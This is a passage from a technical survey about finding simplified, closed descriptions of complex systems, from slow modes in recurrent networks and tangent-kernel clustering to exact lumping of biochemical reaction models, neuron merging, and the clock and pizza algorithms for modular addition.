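Trained networks can share a slow variable because the task requires it or because the training method favours it. The second explanation has gained support. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), researchers trained networks one after another and penalised each for activity that was linearly predictable from that of the earlier networks. The later networks still solved the standard tasks, but without fixed-point attractors or slow manifolds. They kept the information in constantly changing patterns of activity, and some performed better than usual in difficult conditions outside the training range.

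*Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) uses a simple linear model to show why ordinary training favours slow variables. The network receives a number and must output it after a delay τ. The task does not constrain what the network does during the delay.

The solution with the smallest weights is a single slow mode that receives the input, holds it and feeds the output. For all but the shortest delays, this mode hardly fades. A network can use less activity by passing a faint signal along a chain of modes that amplify it, so that it reaches full size only around time τ. The total activity of a network of N units is at least τ/N, so a larger network can be less active.

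Gradient descent from small initial weights finds a solution much like the single slow mode, so the slow variables in trained networks partly reflect a bias toward small weights. Brains and networks under other pressures may use different solutions, although one alternative, the quiet chain, amplifies noise.

The chain is also a problem for reducing a network by keeping only the activity patterns with the most variance. In the low-activity solutions, those were not the patterns with the most influence on the output. Two or three combinations of units may account for 90% of the variance and still leave out the activity that most affects the output.

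### What plays the part of time in a transformer?

Most large language models are transformers, which have no single state that the same weights update at each token. To apply the method to them, researchers first have to choose what counts as time, which could be token position, layer depth or training step.

Token position played this part in the sentiment networks, where the gap was between 1,000 words and 100, and information about an early word had to survive every later step. A transformer's attention mechanism gives it direct access to earlier tokens, so an early word can affect a late one without fading in between. No single matrix carries the past forward, so there is no λ to put into the formula for τ. Researchers can still measure how long a pattern of activation persists from one token to the next, but its persistence may reflect the text more than the network's memory, since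 a passage usually keeps its topic much longer than it keeps a grammatical construction.

If we treat layer depth as time, the Jacobian changes at every step because each layer has its own weights, so a mode of one layer may not be a mode of the next. It is also hard to distinguish a slow mode from one that never changes over only a few dozen layers. Transformers make this harder because each layer adds its output to a running total, which preserves information by default.

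Training is a better match for the enzyme, because gradient descent applies the same rule to the same weights thousands of times. In some simple networks, theorists can also calculate the speeds exactly. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) does this for a two-layer linear network that learns about objects with two properties, shape and colour. Its abstraction score measures how consistently the network represents shape. The score is the cosine of the angle between two directions in the network's activity, the one from red circles to red squares and the one from blue circles to blue squares. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

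The score depends on two modes. The shape mode separates squares from circles. The interaction mode separates red squares and blue circles from the other two combinations, and it pulls the two directions apart. Let a be the strength of a mode in the network (suitably scaled), x its strength in the inputs and y its strength in the outputs the network has to learn. Then

da/dt = 2γ·x·y·a/(1 + a)²

where γ is a constant that is larger when training penalises large output weights less. While a is small, the mode grows exponentially at the rate 2γ·x·y, so modes that are strong in the data come first. If r is the strength of the interaction mode divided by that of the shape mode, the abstraction score is (1 − r)/(1 + r).

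For example, suppose x·y is 25 times larger for shape than for the interaction, and both modes start at 0.001. The exact solution gives these values, with time in units of 1/(2γ·x·y) for the shape mode:

| Time | Shape mode | Interaction mode | Abstraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| 9.4 | 1.0 | 0.0015 | 0.997 |
| 24 | 4.0 | 0.0026 | 0.999 |
| 235 | 19 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 139 | 26 | 0.69 |

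The shape mode reaches a strength of 1 after 9.4 units of time, and the interaction mode takes 25 times as long. Between those times, the network represents shape with almost perfect consistency. As the interaction mode strengthens, the score falls towards its final value of 0.67. Yang and colleagues observed a similar rise and fall in a deep image network, where the score levelled off well below 1.

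During training, the variables worth keeping are the fast ones, because the network hasn't yet learned the slow ones, whereas in the enzyme reaction the slow variable is worth keeping. A summary based on the fast variables works for only part of the run, much as the pair in the four-state chain was a natural latent only over a certain range of horizons. An abstraction that looks clean halfway through training may therefore be less clean at the end.

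The solution itself relies on timescale separation, because it assumes that the output weights are always at their best values for the current features, as if they learned much faster than everything else. Yang and colleagues show that the main behaviour remains when the output weights learn at a finite speed. A bigger limitation is that the network is linear. When Yang and colleagues extended the theory to networks with ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, the score depended less on what the network had to learn and more on the inputs. The calculation gives a reason to expect a gap in speeds during a language model's training, but it does not give the size of that gap.

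### From the tangent kernel to a random walk

A 2026 post on the blog Fruit of Preterition proposes a way to find slow variables without choosing a clock. It responds to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), a research agenda calling for tools that separate relevant from irrelevant variables with bounded error. The agenda is inspired by renormalisation, a method in physics for removing small-scale detail in stages.

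The proposal starts from the empirical neural tangent kernel. For a network with output f and parameters θ₁, θ₂ and so on, the kernel assigns a number to every pair of inputs:

K(x, x′) = Σₚ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ)·(∂f(x′)/∂θₚ)

This number measures how much a small training step on x would change the output for x′. If it is large, the network uses many of the same parameters in the same way for both inputs. Summing over inputs instead of parameters gives a second matrix, which shows how strongly each pair of parameters is coupled. The two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues.

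The post then turns either matrix into a Markov chain and groups its states:

1. Make every entry non-negative, for example by taking the absolute cosine similarity between gradients.
2. Correct for crowding, so that a type of input doesn't count for more just because the dataset has many examples of it.
3. Divide each row by its total. The entries are now the probabilities of a random walk that prefers to step between strongly coupled inputs.
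4. Calculate the eigenvalues and convert each into a time constant, −1/ln λ. Look for a gap, and let m be the number of eigenvalues above it.
5. Use the m leading eigenvectors to give every input m coordinates. If the groups are well separated, the inputs cluster at the corners of a simplex.
6. Apply PCCA+, an algorithm that chemists use to find the long-lived shapes of molecules. It locates the corners and describes every other input as a mixture of them, such as 80% one group and 20% another.
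7. Calculate the probabilities of moving between groups. This gives a smaller chain, which can go through the same procedure again.

For example, suppose there are four inputs, two pictures of cats and two of lorries, with a cosine similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.001 between pairs. Each row of the similarity matrix adds up to 2.002. Dividing each entry by this sum gives transition probabilities of 0.4995 within a pair and 0.0005 between pairs, which is the four-state chain from the previous section. Two of its eigenvalues lie above the gap, so there are two groups, and the slow mode decays over about 500 steps. The simplex is a line with the cats at one end and the lorries at the other.

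However, the 500 steps don't correspond to anything the network does. In the sentiment networks, a time constant of 1,000 words described how long the network remembered something, but here a long time constant means only that the network's response to one group is largely unrelated to its response to another. The author acknowledges that treating a fixed table of similarities as a random walk is a modelling choice. The post outlines a more ambitious version that would group states by what they predict, as causal states do. That walk would have a direction in time, so it would need a generalised form of PCCA+.

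The post reports no experiments, and the blog's *Notes* page describes posts of this kind as rough and provisional, written up by Claude from the author's drafts. The mathematics of the random walk and PCCA+ is established. It is a conjecture that a real network's kernel has a clear gap, that the resulting groups mean anything to people, and that the gap widens during training. The author hopes a gap will show when the smaller description can be trusted, but doesn't derive the error bound the agenda requires. The enzyme reaction gives reason for caution because its rate law could fail even when the speeds were well separated.

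The author also expects the groups to be much clearer among inputs than among parameters, where every parameter may appear connected to every other. This could be because a parameter works with different sets of other parameters on different inputs, so averaging over all inputs blurs the groups. To test this, the author proposes clustering the inputs first, then recalculating the parameter matrix within each cluster. If the parameter groups don't become clearer, this explanation is wrong.

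Related experiments give mixed support. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, examined the kernel's eigenvectors in a small network that does modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, and whose wave-shaped features are already known. The leading eigenvectors formed two blocks of 56. One matched the features of the two separate numbers, with an overlap of 27.5 out of a possible 28, but this match was present before training because of how the kernel is built. The other matched the features of the sum, with an overlap of 26.5, and this match developed during training. Random directions had an overlap of about 1.8. In Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, the leading eigenvectors matched grammatical features better than the same number of principal components of the activations did.

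Grouping parameters has worked less well. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* compares ways of sorting pieces of 20 small networks into known mechanisms, using networks whose weights researchers had already split into pieces. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, grouping pieces that mattered for the same inputs scored 0.99, while a gradient-based measure called tangent-field scored 0.21. In a language model with 67 million parameters, the tangent-field groups were also worse at preserving the model's predictions.

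Mayner's procedure differs from the blog's, so these results don't refute the proposal, though they fit its author's doubts about parameters. Given one pair of pieces from the same mechanism and one pair from different mechanisms, the tangent-field measure would rank them correctly about 87% of the time. Sorting the pieces into groups lost much of this information about which pieces belonged together, and PCCA+ would replace that step.

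## A receptor with too many molecular forms to list

The tangent-kernel proposals have to infer from numerical similarities which parts of a network belong together. Biochemists who model signalling proteins often start with a list of which parts affect which, and from it they can derive groupings that are exactly closed. They need such groupings because a complete model of these proteins can have too many variables to write down.

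A typical signalling protein has several sites where it can carry a phosphate group or bind another protein. If each of n sites is either on or off, the protein has 2ⁿ forms, and a complete model has an equation for each. Ten sites give 1,024 forms. If each site can be empty or bind either of two partners, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 forms, and the partners have their own sites. Biologists call this combinatorial complexity. The model of a family of growth-factor receptors in *Specification, annotation, visualization and simulation of a large rule-based model for ERBB* has only 18 proteins but implies far more than 10¹⁰⁰ molecular species, which is far more than the number of molecules in a cell.

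### Sites that ignore one another

Suppose that each site gains a phosphate at rate k and loses it at rate d, whatever the other sites are doing. Let p be the fraction of proteins with a phosphate at one particular site. Then

dp/dt = k(1 − p) − d·p

A protein with two sites shows why no other variable appears. Its four forms make up fractions x₀₀, x₁₀, x₀₁ and x₁₁ of the total, and the fraction with a phosphate at the first site is p₁ = x₁₀ + x₁₁. A change at the second site moves proteins between x₁₀ and x₁₁, or between x₀₀ and x₀₁, and neither move alters p₁. Ten independent sites therefore need 10 equations instead of 1,024.

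If the sites start out independent, the ten fractions also determine how common each of the 1,024 forms is. With k = 3 and d = 1, each site ends up phosphorylated in 75% of the proteins, so about 5.6% of the proteins (0.75¹⁰) carry all ten phosphates.

Now suppose that the first site gains phosphates at a different rate, k′, when the second site already has one:

dp₁/dt = k·x₀₀ + k′·x₀₁ − d·p₁

The fractions p₁ and p₂ don't determine x₀₁. If each site has a phosphate on half the proteins, these could be the same half, which makes x₀₁ zero, or opposite halves, which makes it 0.5. Adding x₁₁ as a third variable restores closure, but the model is then no smaller than the complete one, which also needs only three variables because its four fractions add up to 1.

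With ten sites, the number of equations needed depends on the direction of influence. If one site controls the other nine and they affect nothing, 19 equations are enough. The controlling site needs one, and each of the others needs two, one for the fraction of proteins in which it is on and one for the fraction in which both it and the controlling site are on. If instead the nine sites jointly control the tenth, the modeller has to track every combination. A chain in which each site affects the next also requires tracking every combination, because predicting the last site requires the one before it, and so on back to the first.

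### Fragments of the EGF receptor

*Internal coarse-graining of molecular systems* (Feret, Danos and colleagues, 2009) turned this kind of reasoning into an automatic procedure and applied it to the receptor for epidermal growth factor (EGF). When EGF binds to these receptors on the outside of a cell, they pair up and acquire phosphates. Other proteins then attach on the inside, the last of them SOS.

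Their model consists of 39 rules. Each rule mentions only the sites that an interaction depends on or changes, so it covers every form of the proteins that fits the description. Written out in full, the rules imply 356 species. The procedure reduces them as follows:

1. Remove redundant conditions. One rule lets EGF bind only to an unpaired receptor. In this model receptors can't pair until they have bound EGF, so an empty binding site already implies an unpaired receptor, and the extra condition can go.
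2. Find every rule in which the state of one site affects a change at another. Any group that contains the affected site must also contain the site that affects it.
3. Apply the same reasoning across the bonds between proteins. If the only rules that require a bond are ones that simply break it, record that the site is occupied and leave out the partner's state.
4. List the possible states of each group. These partial descriptions are the fragments, and their concentrations are the new variables.

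Two sites that never share a group may still be correlated. But no rule depends on the correlation, so the modeller can drop it.

The procedure replaces the 356 species with 38 fragments. A larger model of the same system has 66 rules, which imply about 10¹⁹ species but only about 180,000 fragments. Feret and colleagues also simulated the smaller model reaction by reaction, and the fragment equations closely matched the simulated concentrations. The values of the rate constants affect which fragments the procedure finds only through the rules, because a modeller must write separate rules for interactions that run at different speeds. In the extreme case, every species needs its own rule and there is no reduction.

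A modeller cannot always recover the original species from closed groups. Feret and colleagues show this with a protein whose central site must fill before either of two outer sites can. The central and left sites form one closed group, the central and right sites form another, and the equations for each group are exact. Suppose all three sites fill at rate 1 and never empty. If we treat the outer sites as independent once the central site is full, we calculate from the two groups that 11.0% of the proteins are completely full after one unit of time. The correct figure is 12.9%. The estimate is too low because proteins whose central site filled early have had longer to fill both outer sites, so the outer sites tend to be full together.

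Feret and colleagues present fragments as the distinctions that matter within the system, rather than those an outside observer can draw. An experimenter can tell whether SOS reached the receptor through one intermediate protein or two, but if no interaction depends on the route, the model needs no variable for it. This comes close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, since the variables seem to come from the system rather than the person studying it.

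The modeller still influences the fragments, because the procedure starts from a choice of outputs, and different outputs can lead to different fragments for the same molecules (Harmer, Danos and colleagues, 2010, *Intrinsic information carriers in combinatorial dynamical systems*). Fragments also describe only average behaviour, and they are only as accurate as the rules, which are themselves hypotheses about the cell.

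### The condition for an exact lumping

Fragments are sums of species, which makes them a special case of linear lumping. In general, let x be the list of n concentrations, with dx/dt = f(x), and let y = L·x be a shorter list of m new variables. Each row of the matrix L gives the recipe for one of them. The lumping is exact if there is a function g such that

L·f(x) = g(L·x) for every x

In words, any two detailed states with the same y must also have the same dy/dt.

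The Jacobian J(x), which describes how each concentration affects each rate of change, provides a practical test of whether a lumping is exact. The lumping is exact if and only if, for every x, each row of L·J(x) is a linear combination of the rows of L. For the two-molecule model with k = 2 and ℓ = 1, the rows of the Jacobian are (−2, 0) and (2, −1). Multiplying (2, 1) by this matrix gives (−2, −1), a multiple of (2, 1), so the weighted total 2x₁ + x₂ is an exact lumping. The plain total x₁ + x₂ is not, because multiplying (1, 1) by the matrix gives (0, −1), which is not a multiple of (1, 1).

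### Finding the smallest closed set

The test checks a lumping that someone has already proposed. Ovchinnikov, Pérez Verona and colleagues (2020), in *CLUE*, present an algorithm that finds one. The modeller chooses the outputs to preserve, and the algorithm returns the smallest exact linear lumping that contains them. One of their examples has three variables:

dx₁/dt = (x₂ + 2x₃)²

dx₂/dt = 4x₃ − 2x₁

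dx₃/dt = x₁ + x₂

Suppose the modeller wants to preserve x₁. Its rate of change depends on x₂ + 2x₃, so the algorithm adds this combination as a second variable, y₂. The rate of change of y₂ is (4x₃ − 2x₁) + 2(x₁ + x₂), which equals 2y₂. This requires no new variable, so the algorithm stops with two.

For a large model, CLUE does the same thing with matrices. It writes the Jacobian as a sum of constant matrices, each multiplied by a product of concentrations. It then multiplies every row of L by every constant matrix and adds to L any result that isn't a linear combination of the existing rows. When a full round adds nothing, L is closed. Every added row is needed for closure, so no smaller exact lumping can preserve the same outputs. The original version handles rate equations built from sums and products of concentrations. *Exact linear reduction for rational dynamical systems* (2022) extends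 the method to rate laws with concentrations in the denominator, such as the Michaelis–Menten law.

Ovchinnikov and colleagues compared CLUE with ERODE, an earlier program that divides a model's variables into groups and adds up the variables in each group. The table gives the number of variables in three published models.

| Model | Output preserved | Original | ERODE | CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
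| Signalling between *E. coli* cells | The signal molecule | 21 | 19 | 15 |
| Protein with eight identical sites | Free kinase | 65,538 | 167 | 6 |
| Receptor with two adapter proteins | Free ligand | 213 | 66 | 4 |

In the *E. coli* model, CLUE only removed a side branch that has no effect on the signal. In the receptor model, it removed 150 variables and merged the other 63 into four: free ligand (the molecule that activates the receptor), free receptor, bound ligand and paired receptors.

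The protein in the second row has eight sites with four possible states each, so the full model includes 4⁸ forms of the protein plus the two free enzymes. Six variables are enough for any number of sites, because the sites are identical and independent. A simulation of the full model was stopped unfinished after more than six hours. CLUE found the reduction in 98 seconds, and the reduced model ran in 0.005 seconds.

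Eilertsen and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 64% of the models in BioModels, a large public database, had an exact lumping, but that percentage doesn't measure how useful the lumpings are. In the *E. coli* model, ERODE's reduction only summed three end products that affect nothing else.

### Closed variables that are hard to interpret

CLUE guarantees closure, but it cannot check whether the new variables mean anything. Ovchinnikov and colleagues could interpret five of the six variables for a protein with two sites. The sixth was the amount of one form of the protein minus the amounts of several others, and they wrote that it "escaped physical intelligibility".

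The fault lay in how CLUE had expressed the information. If a set of variables is closed, so is any other set that we can convert to it and back by linear combinations. Pogudin and Zhang (2021), in *Interpretable exact linear reductions via positivity*, use this freedom to look for a more readable set. They illustrate the problem with a molecule A that has two identical sites, each of which can bind a molecule X. Writing U for an empty site and X for a full one, CLUE reduces the model's five variables to three:

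- X, the amount of free X
- A_XU + A_UX + 2A_XX, the number of full sites
- A_UU − A_XX

The third can be negative, so it is not the amount of anything. But doubling it and adding the second gives 2A_UU + A_XU + A_UX, which is the number of empty sites. Replacing the third with this number keeps all the information, and a biochemist can understand every quantity in the new set.

Their algorithm searches for equivalent sets with no negative coefficients and picks the one with the fewest terms. For the protein with many sites, it gives the two free enzymes and the number of sites in each of the four states. They also applied it to two models that CLUE had already reduced, one of an immune receptor (from 354 variables to 69) and one of a hormone receptor (from 470 to 322). They report that the variables they could not interpret disappeared in all three cases. However, they judged this themselves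 by looking at the results, and they acknowledge that "interpretability is not a formal mathematical property".

Non-negative sums are a useful guide, but other variables can be meaningful too. *Exact hierarchical reductions of dynamical models via linear transformations* (Demin, Demitraki and Pogudin, 2023) describes an enzyme that switches between an active and an inactive form. The amount of active enzyme, minus a fixed multiple of the inactive amount, shrinks at a rate proportional to itself. This difference measures how far the two forms are from balance, so the minus sign is meaningful. Sometimes a variable has no non-negative equivalent. Pogudin and Zhang constructed a two-variable system in which x₁ − x₂ is closed and the only equivalent variables are its multiples.

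A system can also have many closed summaries, as the random walk between communities did. The model of A and X has infinitely many, because the total amounts of A and X never change, so any weighted sum of the two totals is closed. These sums give no information about how binding proceeds. Demin and colleagues' algorithm produces a chain of exact lumpings, each more detailed than the last, without needing a list of outputs to preserve. For this model, the lumpings have one, two, three and four variables. Someone still has to decide which level is useful, and the numbers of empty and full sites do not appear until the third.

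### Lumping with a tolerance

Exact lumping is fragile because it often depends on rate constants being exactly equal, and biologists can measure them only roughly. If the eight sites of a protein differ slightly, the six-variable model is no longer exact. *Approximate Constrained Lumping of Chemical Reaction Networks* therefore adds a tolerance, ε, to CLUE. The algorithm subtracts from each candidate row the part that the existing rows cover, and adds the remainder only if its length exceeds ε.

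The paper proves a limit on the resulting error. If η is the largest mismatch in the rates of change between the lumping and an exact one over a period T, the error is at most

η·(e^(aT) − 1)/a

where a is larger when the rates are more sensitive to the concentrations. The error is therefore proportional to the mismatch, but the guarantee weakens quickly with time. With a = 1 and T = 10, the multiplier is about 22,000. The real errors are usually far smaller, so in practice the researchers choose a target size, search for a tolerance that achieves it and then compare simulations.

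To test robustness, they randomly changed every rate constant in the multisite model by up to 5%, which ruled out any exact reduction. For a protein with five sites, they still reduced 1,032 variables to 4, with a final error of 0.6%. Finding this reduction took about six hours, whereas simulating the original model takes 13 seconds, so the reduction saves time only if the model must be run very often. A model with four variables may also be easier to understand.

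One published model, of the daily clock of a fungus, could be reduced from 39 variables to 21 without introducing error, and to 5 with a final error below 0.02%. Removing one more variable raised the error to 33%. In another, a 17-variable model of cell death, the final error was 1% with 14 variables, 93% with 12 and 18% with 2, so a larger reduced model is not always more accurate.

The 14-variable version of the paper's 24-variable receptor model predicts the final amount of phosphorylation to within 0.01%, but its error earlier in the response reaches almost half the final amount. It would suit a biologist who needs only the final level, but not one studying how quickly the receptor responds.

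Approximation also makes the variables harder to interpret. The algorithm makes each new row of L perpendicular to the earlier ones. Two rows with no negative coefficients can be perpendicular only if they have no molecules in common, so variables that share molecules will usually mix positive and negative coefficients. To get readable variables, a modeller would need a separate step after the approximate lumping, like Pogudin and Zhang's.

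## Grouping neurons: from exact duplicates to the algorithm for modular addition

Exact lumping also works on neurons when one of them duplicates another. Suppose two neurons receive the same inputs x, but the second has weights twice as large:

h₁ = ReLU(w·x)

h₂ = ReLU(2w·x)

ReLU only replaces negative values with zero, so doubling its input doubles its output, and h₂ = 2h₁ for every x. If the next layer uses 3h₁ + h₂, we can replace that sum with 5h₁ and delete the second neuron without changing the network's output.

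With weights of −2w this would fail, because the second neuron would be active only when the first was inactive. Other activation functions have other kinds of duplicate. For tanh, an S-shaped function, doubling the weights doesn't double the output, but reversing their signs reverses the output's sign. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) gives a complete test for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Such a network can shrink without changing its outputs only if some unit has zero incoming weights or zero outgoing weights, or if two units have identical or exactly opposite incoming weights and biases (the constants added to their inputs).

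### Exact groups in trained networks

In deeper networks, merging neurons in one layer can create duplicates in the next. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) uses this to define groups across a whole network. Neurons in a group must have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. In one example, a neuron receives weights of 1 and 3 from a group of two, and its neighbour receives 2 and 2. The two neurons in the first group always have equal activations, so only the total weight of 4 matters, and the two receiving neurons also form a group. Prabhakar's algorithm starts with each layer as a single group and splits any group whose neurons don't meet these conditions, which gives the smallest network that this kind of grouping allows.

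Ressi, Romanello and colleagues (2024), in *Compressing neural networks via formal methods*, point out that this is a known form of lumping for Markov chains. Here the weights coming into the neurons have to match, whereas in the four-state chain the probabilities going out of the states had to match. Ressi and colleagues extend the method to ReLU neurons with proportional weights, such as h₁ and h₂.

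Trained networks hardly ever contain exact groups. Farrugia-Roberts notes that exactly compressible settings of the weights have measure zero, so weights chosen at random would practically never be exactly compressible, although training doesn't choose weights at random. Chau, Křetínský and Mohr write in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (2023) that the equality needed for an exact reduction "virtually never holds for real-world neural networks". Ressi and colleagues had to add redundancy to a trained layer by overwriting some of its weights before they could test their method.

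Limiting the inputs makes exact reduction more practical. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) looks for neurons that are either always active or never active over a stated range of inputs. A neuron that is never active can be removed. One that is always active only passes on a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can be merged with others like it. The search takes only minutes on networks with five layers of 100 neurons or two layers of 800. The smaller network matches the original exactly only within the stated range.

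### Groups with a tolerance

Prabhakar also allows the biases and total weights within a group to differ by up to a tolerance δ. The best grouping may then not be unique. Suppose three neurons each have one incoming weight, the weights are 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and δ is 0.2. The middle neuron can join either of the others, but all three can't form one group. Two researchers could reasonably choose different groups and get networks of the same size. Finding good groups is also hard. For tanh networks, Farrugia-Roberts proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network lies within a given distance of one that compresses to a given size, so nobody knows a fast method that always works.

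Errors can grow from layer to layer. In Prabhakar's analysis of ReLU networks, an error of ε in one layer's activations becomes at most aε + b in the next, where a is the number of neurons in a layer multiplied by the largest weight, and b is the new error from merging. The proof also doubles the error between layers, so after k layers the bound is

b·[(2a)ᵏ − 1]/(2a − 1)

This formula includes Chau and colleagues' correction. With 100 neurons per layer and a largest weight of 0.1, a is 10, and the bound is 421b after three layers and about 168,000b after five. Chau and colleagues prove a tighter bound that still grows geometrically with depth, and they call it "not very practical". In their experiments, the error on new images was close to the error on the images they had used to build the smaller network, and mostly lower. The bound for approximate lumping of reactions also overestimated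 the error, but it grew with time instead of depth. Xiang and Shao (2022), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, avoid some of this overestimation by computing how far apart the outputs of two particular networks can be.

Chau and colleagues removed neurons from networks that recognise handwritten digits, replacing each one with a weighted combination of several others, fitted to the network's activations on sample images. In networks with four layers of at least 400 neurons, they could remove 80% of the neurons without much loss of accuracy, compared with 55% for Prabhakar's kind of grouping. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, lost accuracy sooner.

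Replacing a ReLU neuron with a combination of others is rarely exact. Suppose a neuron's input is u + v, and we replace it with two neurons whose inputs are u and v and add their outputs. When u = 3 and v = 2, both versions give 5, but when v = −2, the original gives 1 and the replacement gives 3. Ressi and colleagues found that their merging did not change the output when they forced all the weights in the layer to be positive, but that accuracy fell quickly when the weights had mixed signs.

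The results of merging neurons also depend on the information used. Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026), in *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, separated choosing groups of neurons from constructing one representative neuron per group. In ten digit-recognition networks, the best results came from choosing the groups by their weights and then fitting each representative to the group's activations. Random noise worked well in place of real images for the fitting, but badly for choosing groups by activation. Chau and colleagues had found activations more useful than weights overall. The findings may differ because Kuniya and Ohkubo compared outgoing as well as incoming weights, and so took into account how each neuron affects the next layer.

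Language models seem to have fewer redundant neurons. *Cut Less, Fold More* (Saukh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared deleting neurons with folding, which replaces each group of similar neurons with its average. Folding was introduced in *Forget the Data and Fine-Tuning! Just Fold the Network to Compress* (Wang, Šikić and colleagues, 2025). Across more than 1,000 trained image networks, folding usually preserved more accuracy than deletion. The researchers also compressed 18 language models with 60 million parameters each, changing only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. In one model, a 20% reduction raised perplexity from 32 to 47 with folding and to 55 with deletion. A 50% reduction raised it to 221 with folding and 399 with deletion. After folding by half, all 18 models had a perplexity of at least 165. These models are very small and weren't retrained after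 compression, but the results give little reason to expect that most neurons in a language model are duplicates.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Merging neurons makes a network smaller, but the remaining neurons may be just as hard to interpret. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, is a way to test an interpretation of a network. A researcher proposes an algorithm that people can understand and matches each of its variables to some part of the network's activity. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing any of its variables always gives the same answer as making the corresponding change to the network's activity.

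Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the proposed algorithm first calculates S = a + b and then S + c. The test goes as follows:

1. Run the network on 4, 5 and 6, and record the activity matched to S. In the algorithm, S is 9.
2. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activity matched to S with the recorded activity.
3. Compare the answers. The algorithm now gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should too.

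The researcher repeats this with many pairs of inputs. A network that adds b and c first would give the same sums in normal use, but it might have no activity that corresponds to S, in which case it would fail the test.

Closure alone is weaker because it can fail when an experimenter forces the system into an unusual state, as in the modified four-state chain. Exact lumping of rate equations is closer to causal abstraction because its condition must hold for every state, including those that only an experimenter could produce.

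The two methods work in opposite directions, though. A biologist chooses the outputs to preserve, and CLUE derives the new variables and their equations. With causal abstraction, the researcher starts with the equations, in the form of an algorithm, and searches the network for variables that satisfy them. The advantage is that people already understand the algorithm, but a sufficiently flexible search may find variables that fit an algorithm the network doesn't use.

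### Adding on a clock

Researchers have studied these questions most closely in small networks that do modular addition, keeping only the remainder after division by a prime p. With p = 59, for example, 40 + 30 gives 11. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network did this. Their algorithm became known as the clock because it adds numbers by adding angles:

1. Place each number on a circle. The number a goes at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, so its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the numbers from 0 to p go round the circle.
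2. Multiply the coordinates of a and b to get those of the sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The correct answer scores 1, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

One frequency isn't enough to separate the correct answer clearly from the others. With p = 59 and k = 1, an answer that is wrong by 1 still scores 0.994. With k = 15, that answer scores −0.03, but an answer that is wrong by 4 scores 0.994. The network therefore adds the scores from a few frequencies, and only the correct answer scores 1 on all of them.

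*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found that similar networks can use a different method. The pizza algorithm also starts by placing a and b on a circle, but then takes the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle:

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second factor gives a direction halfway between the two points, and the first gives the distance from the centre, with a minus sign if the average lies in the opposite direction. The network then doubles the angle. This gives the angle of the sum, w(a + b), in both cases, because opposite directions differ by half a turn and doubling makes that a full turn. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives the resulting score for an answer c:

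|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score, and the first depends on the difference between a and b. Researchers can therefore tell the algorithms apart by checking whether the scores depend on that difference. For 10 + 39, the clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 at every frequency. The pizza gives it only 0.03 at k = 1, because the two points are almost opposite each other and their average is close to the centre. The pizza's score rises to 0.39 at k = 15, so another frequency can make up for the weak one.

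A network's design may influence which method it learns. The clock has to multiply its inputs, whereas the pizza needs only absolute values. Two ReLU neurons can calculate an absolute value, since |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u). *The Clock and the Pizza* argues that networks with no built-in tendency to multiply may be more likely to learn the pizza. *Modular addition without black-boxes* notes that the pizza appeared in small transformers with constant attention, in which each token's weight doesn't depend on what the token is.

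This explanation still left part of the network unexplained. The study that discovered the pizza algorithm had tested every possible input to confirm that one layer doubles the angles, but had not worked out how. The 2024 paper tries to explain that step, and describes the layer as carrying out numerical integration.

### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. We can therefore add two numbers modulo 15 by adding their remainders modulo 3 and modulo 5 separately and combining the results.

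Each set of remainders is an exact lumping. If we know the remainders of two numbers when divided by 3, we know the remainder of their sum, so the grouping is closed under addition. A prime such as 59 has no exact grouping like this, apart from putting every number in one group or each in its own, but it does have approximate ones. At frequency 15, numbers that are 4 apart land at almost the same point on the circle, because 59/15 is about 3.93. A number's position on the circle therefore works like an approximate remainder, and a few different frequencies together identify the answer.

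The paper finds this pattern in both kinds of network. In a published pizza network, a neuron with frequency 15 that responds strongly to some number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. After the researchers relabelled the numbers, the pizza neurons looked almost identical to the simple neurons they had described elsewhere. For example, replacing each number n with 15n modulo 59 turns 0, 4, 8 and 12 into 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a neuron with frequency 15 then looks like one with frequency 1.

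Whether this makes the clock and the pizza the same algorithm depends on what we want to predict. Approximate remainders may be enough to predict the network's answer, but they are not enough to predict its scores, because 10 + 39 produces a weak signal at frequency 1 in one network and a strong signal in the other. The lower-level description is more accurate than the higher-level one but applies to fewer networks.

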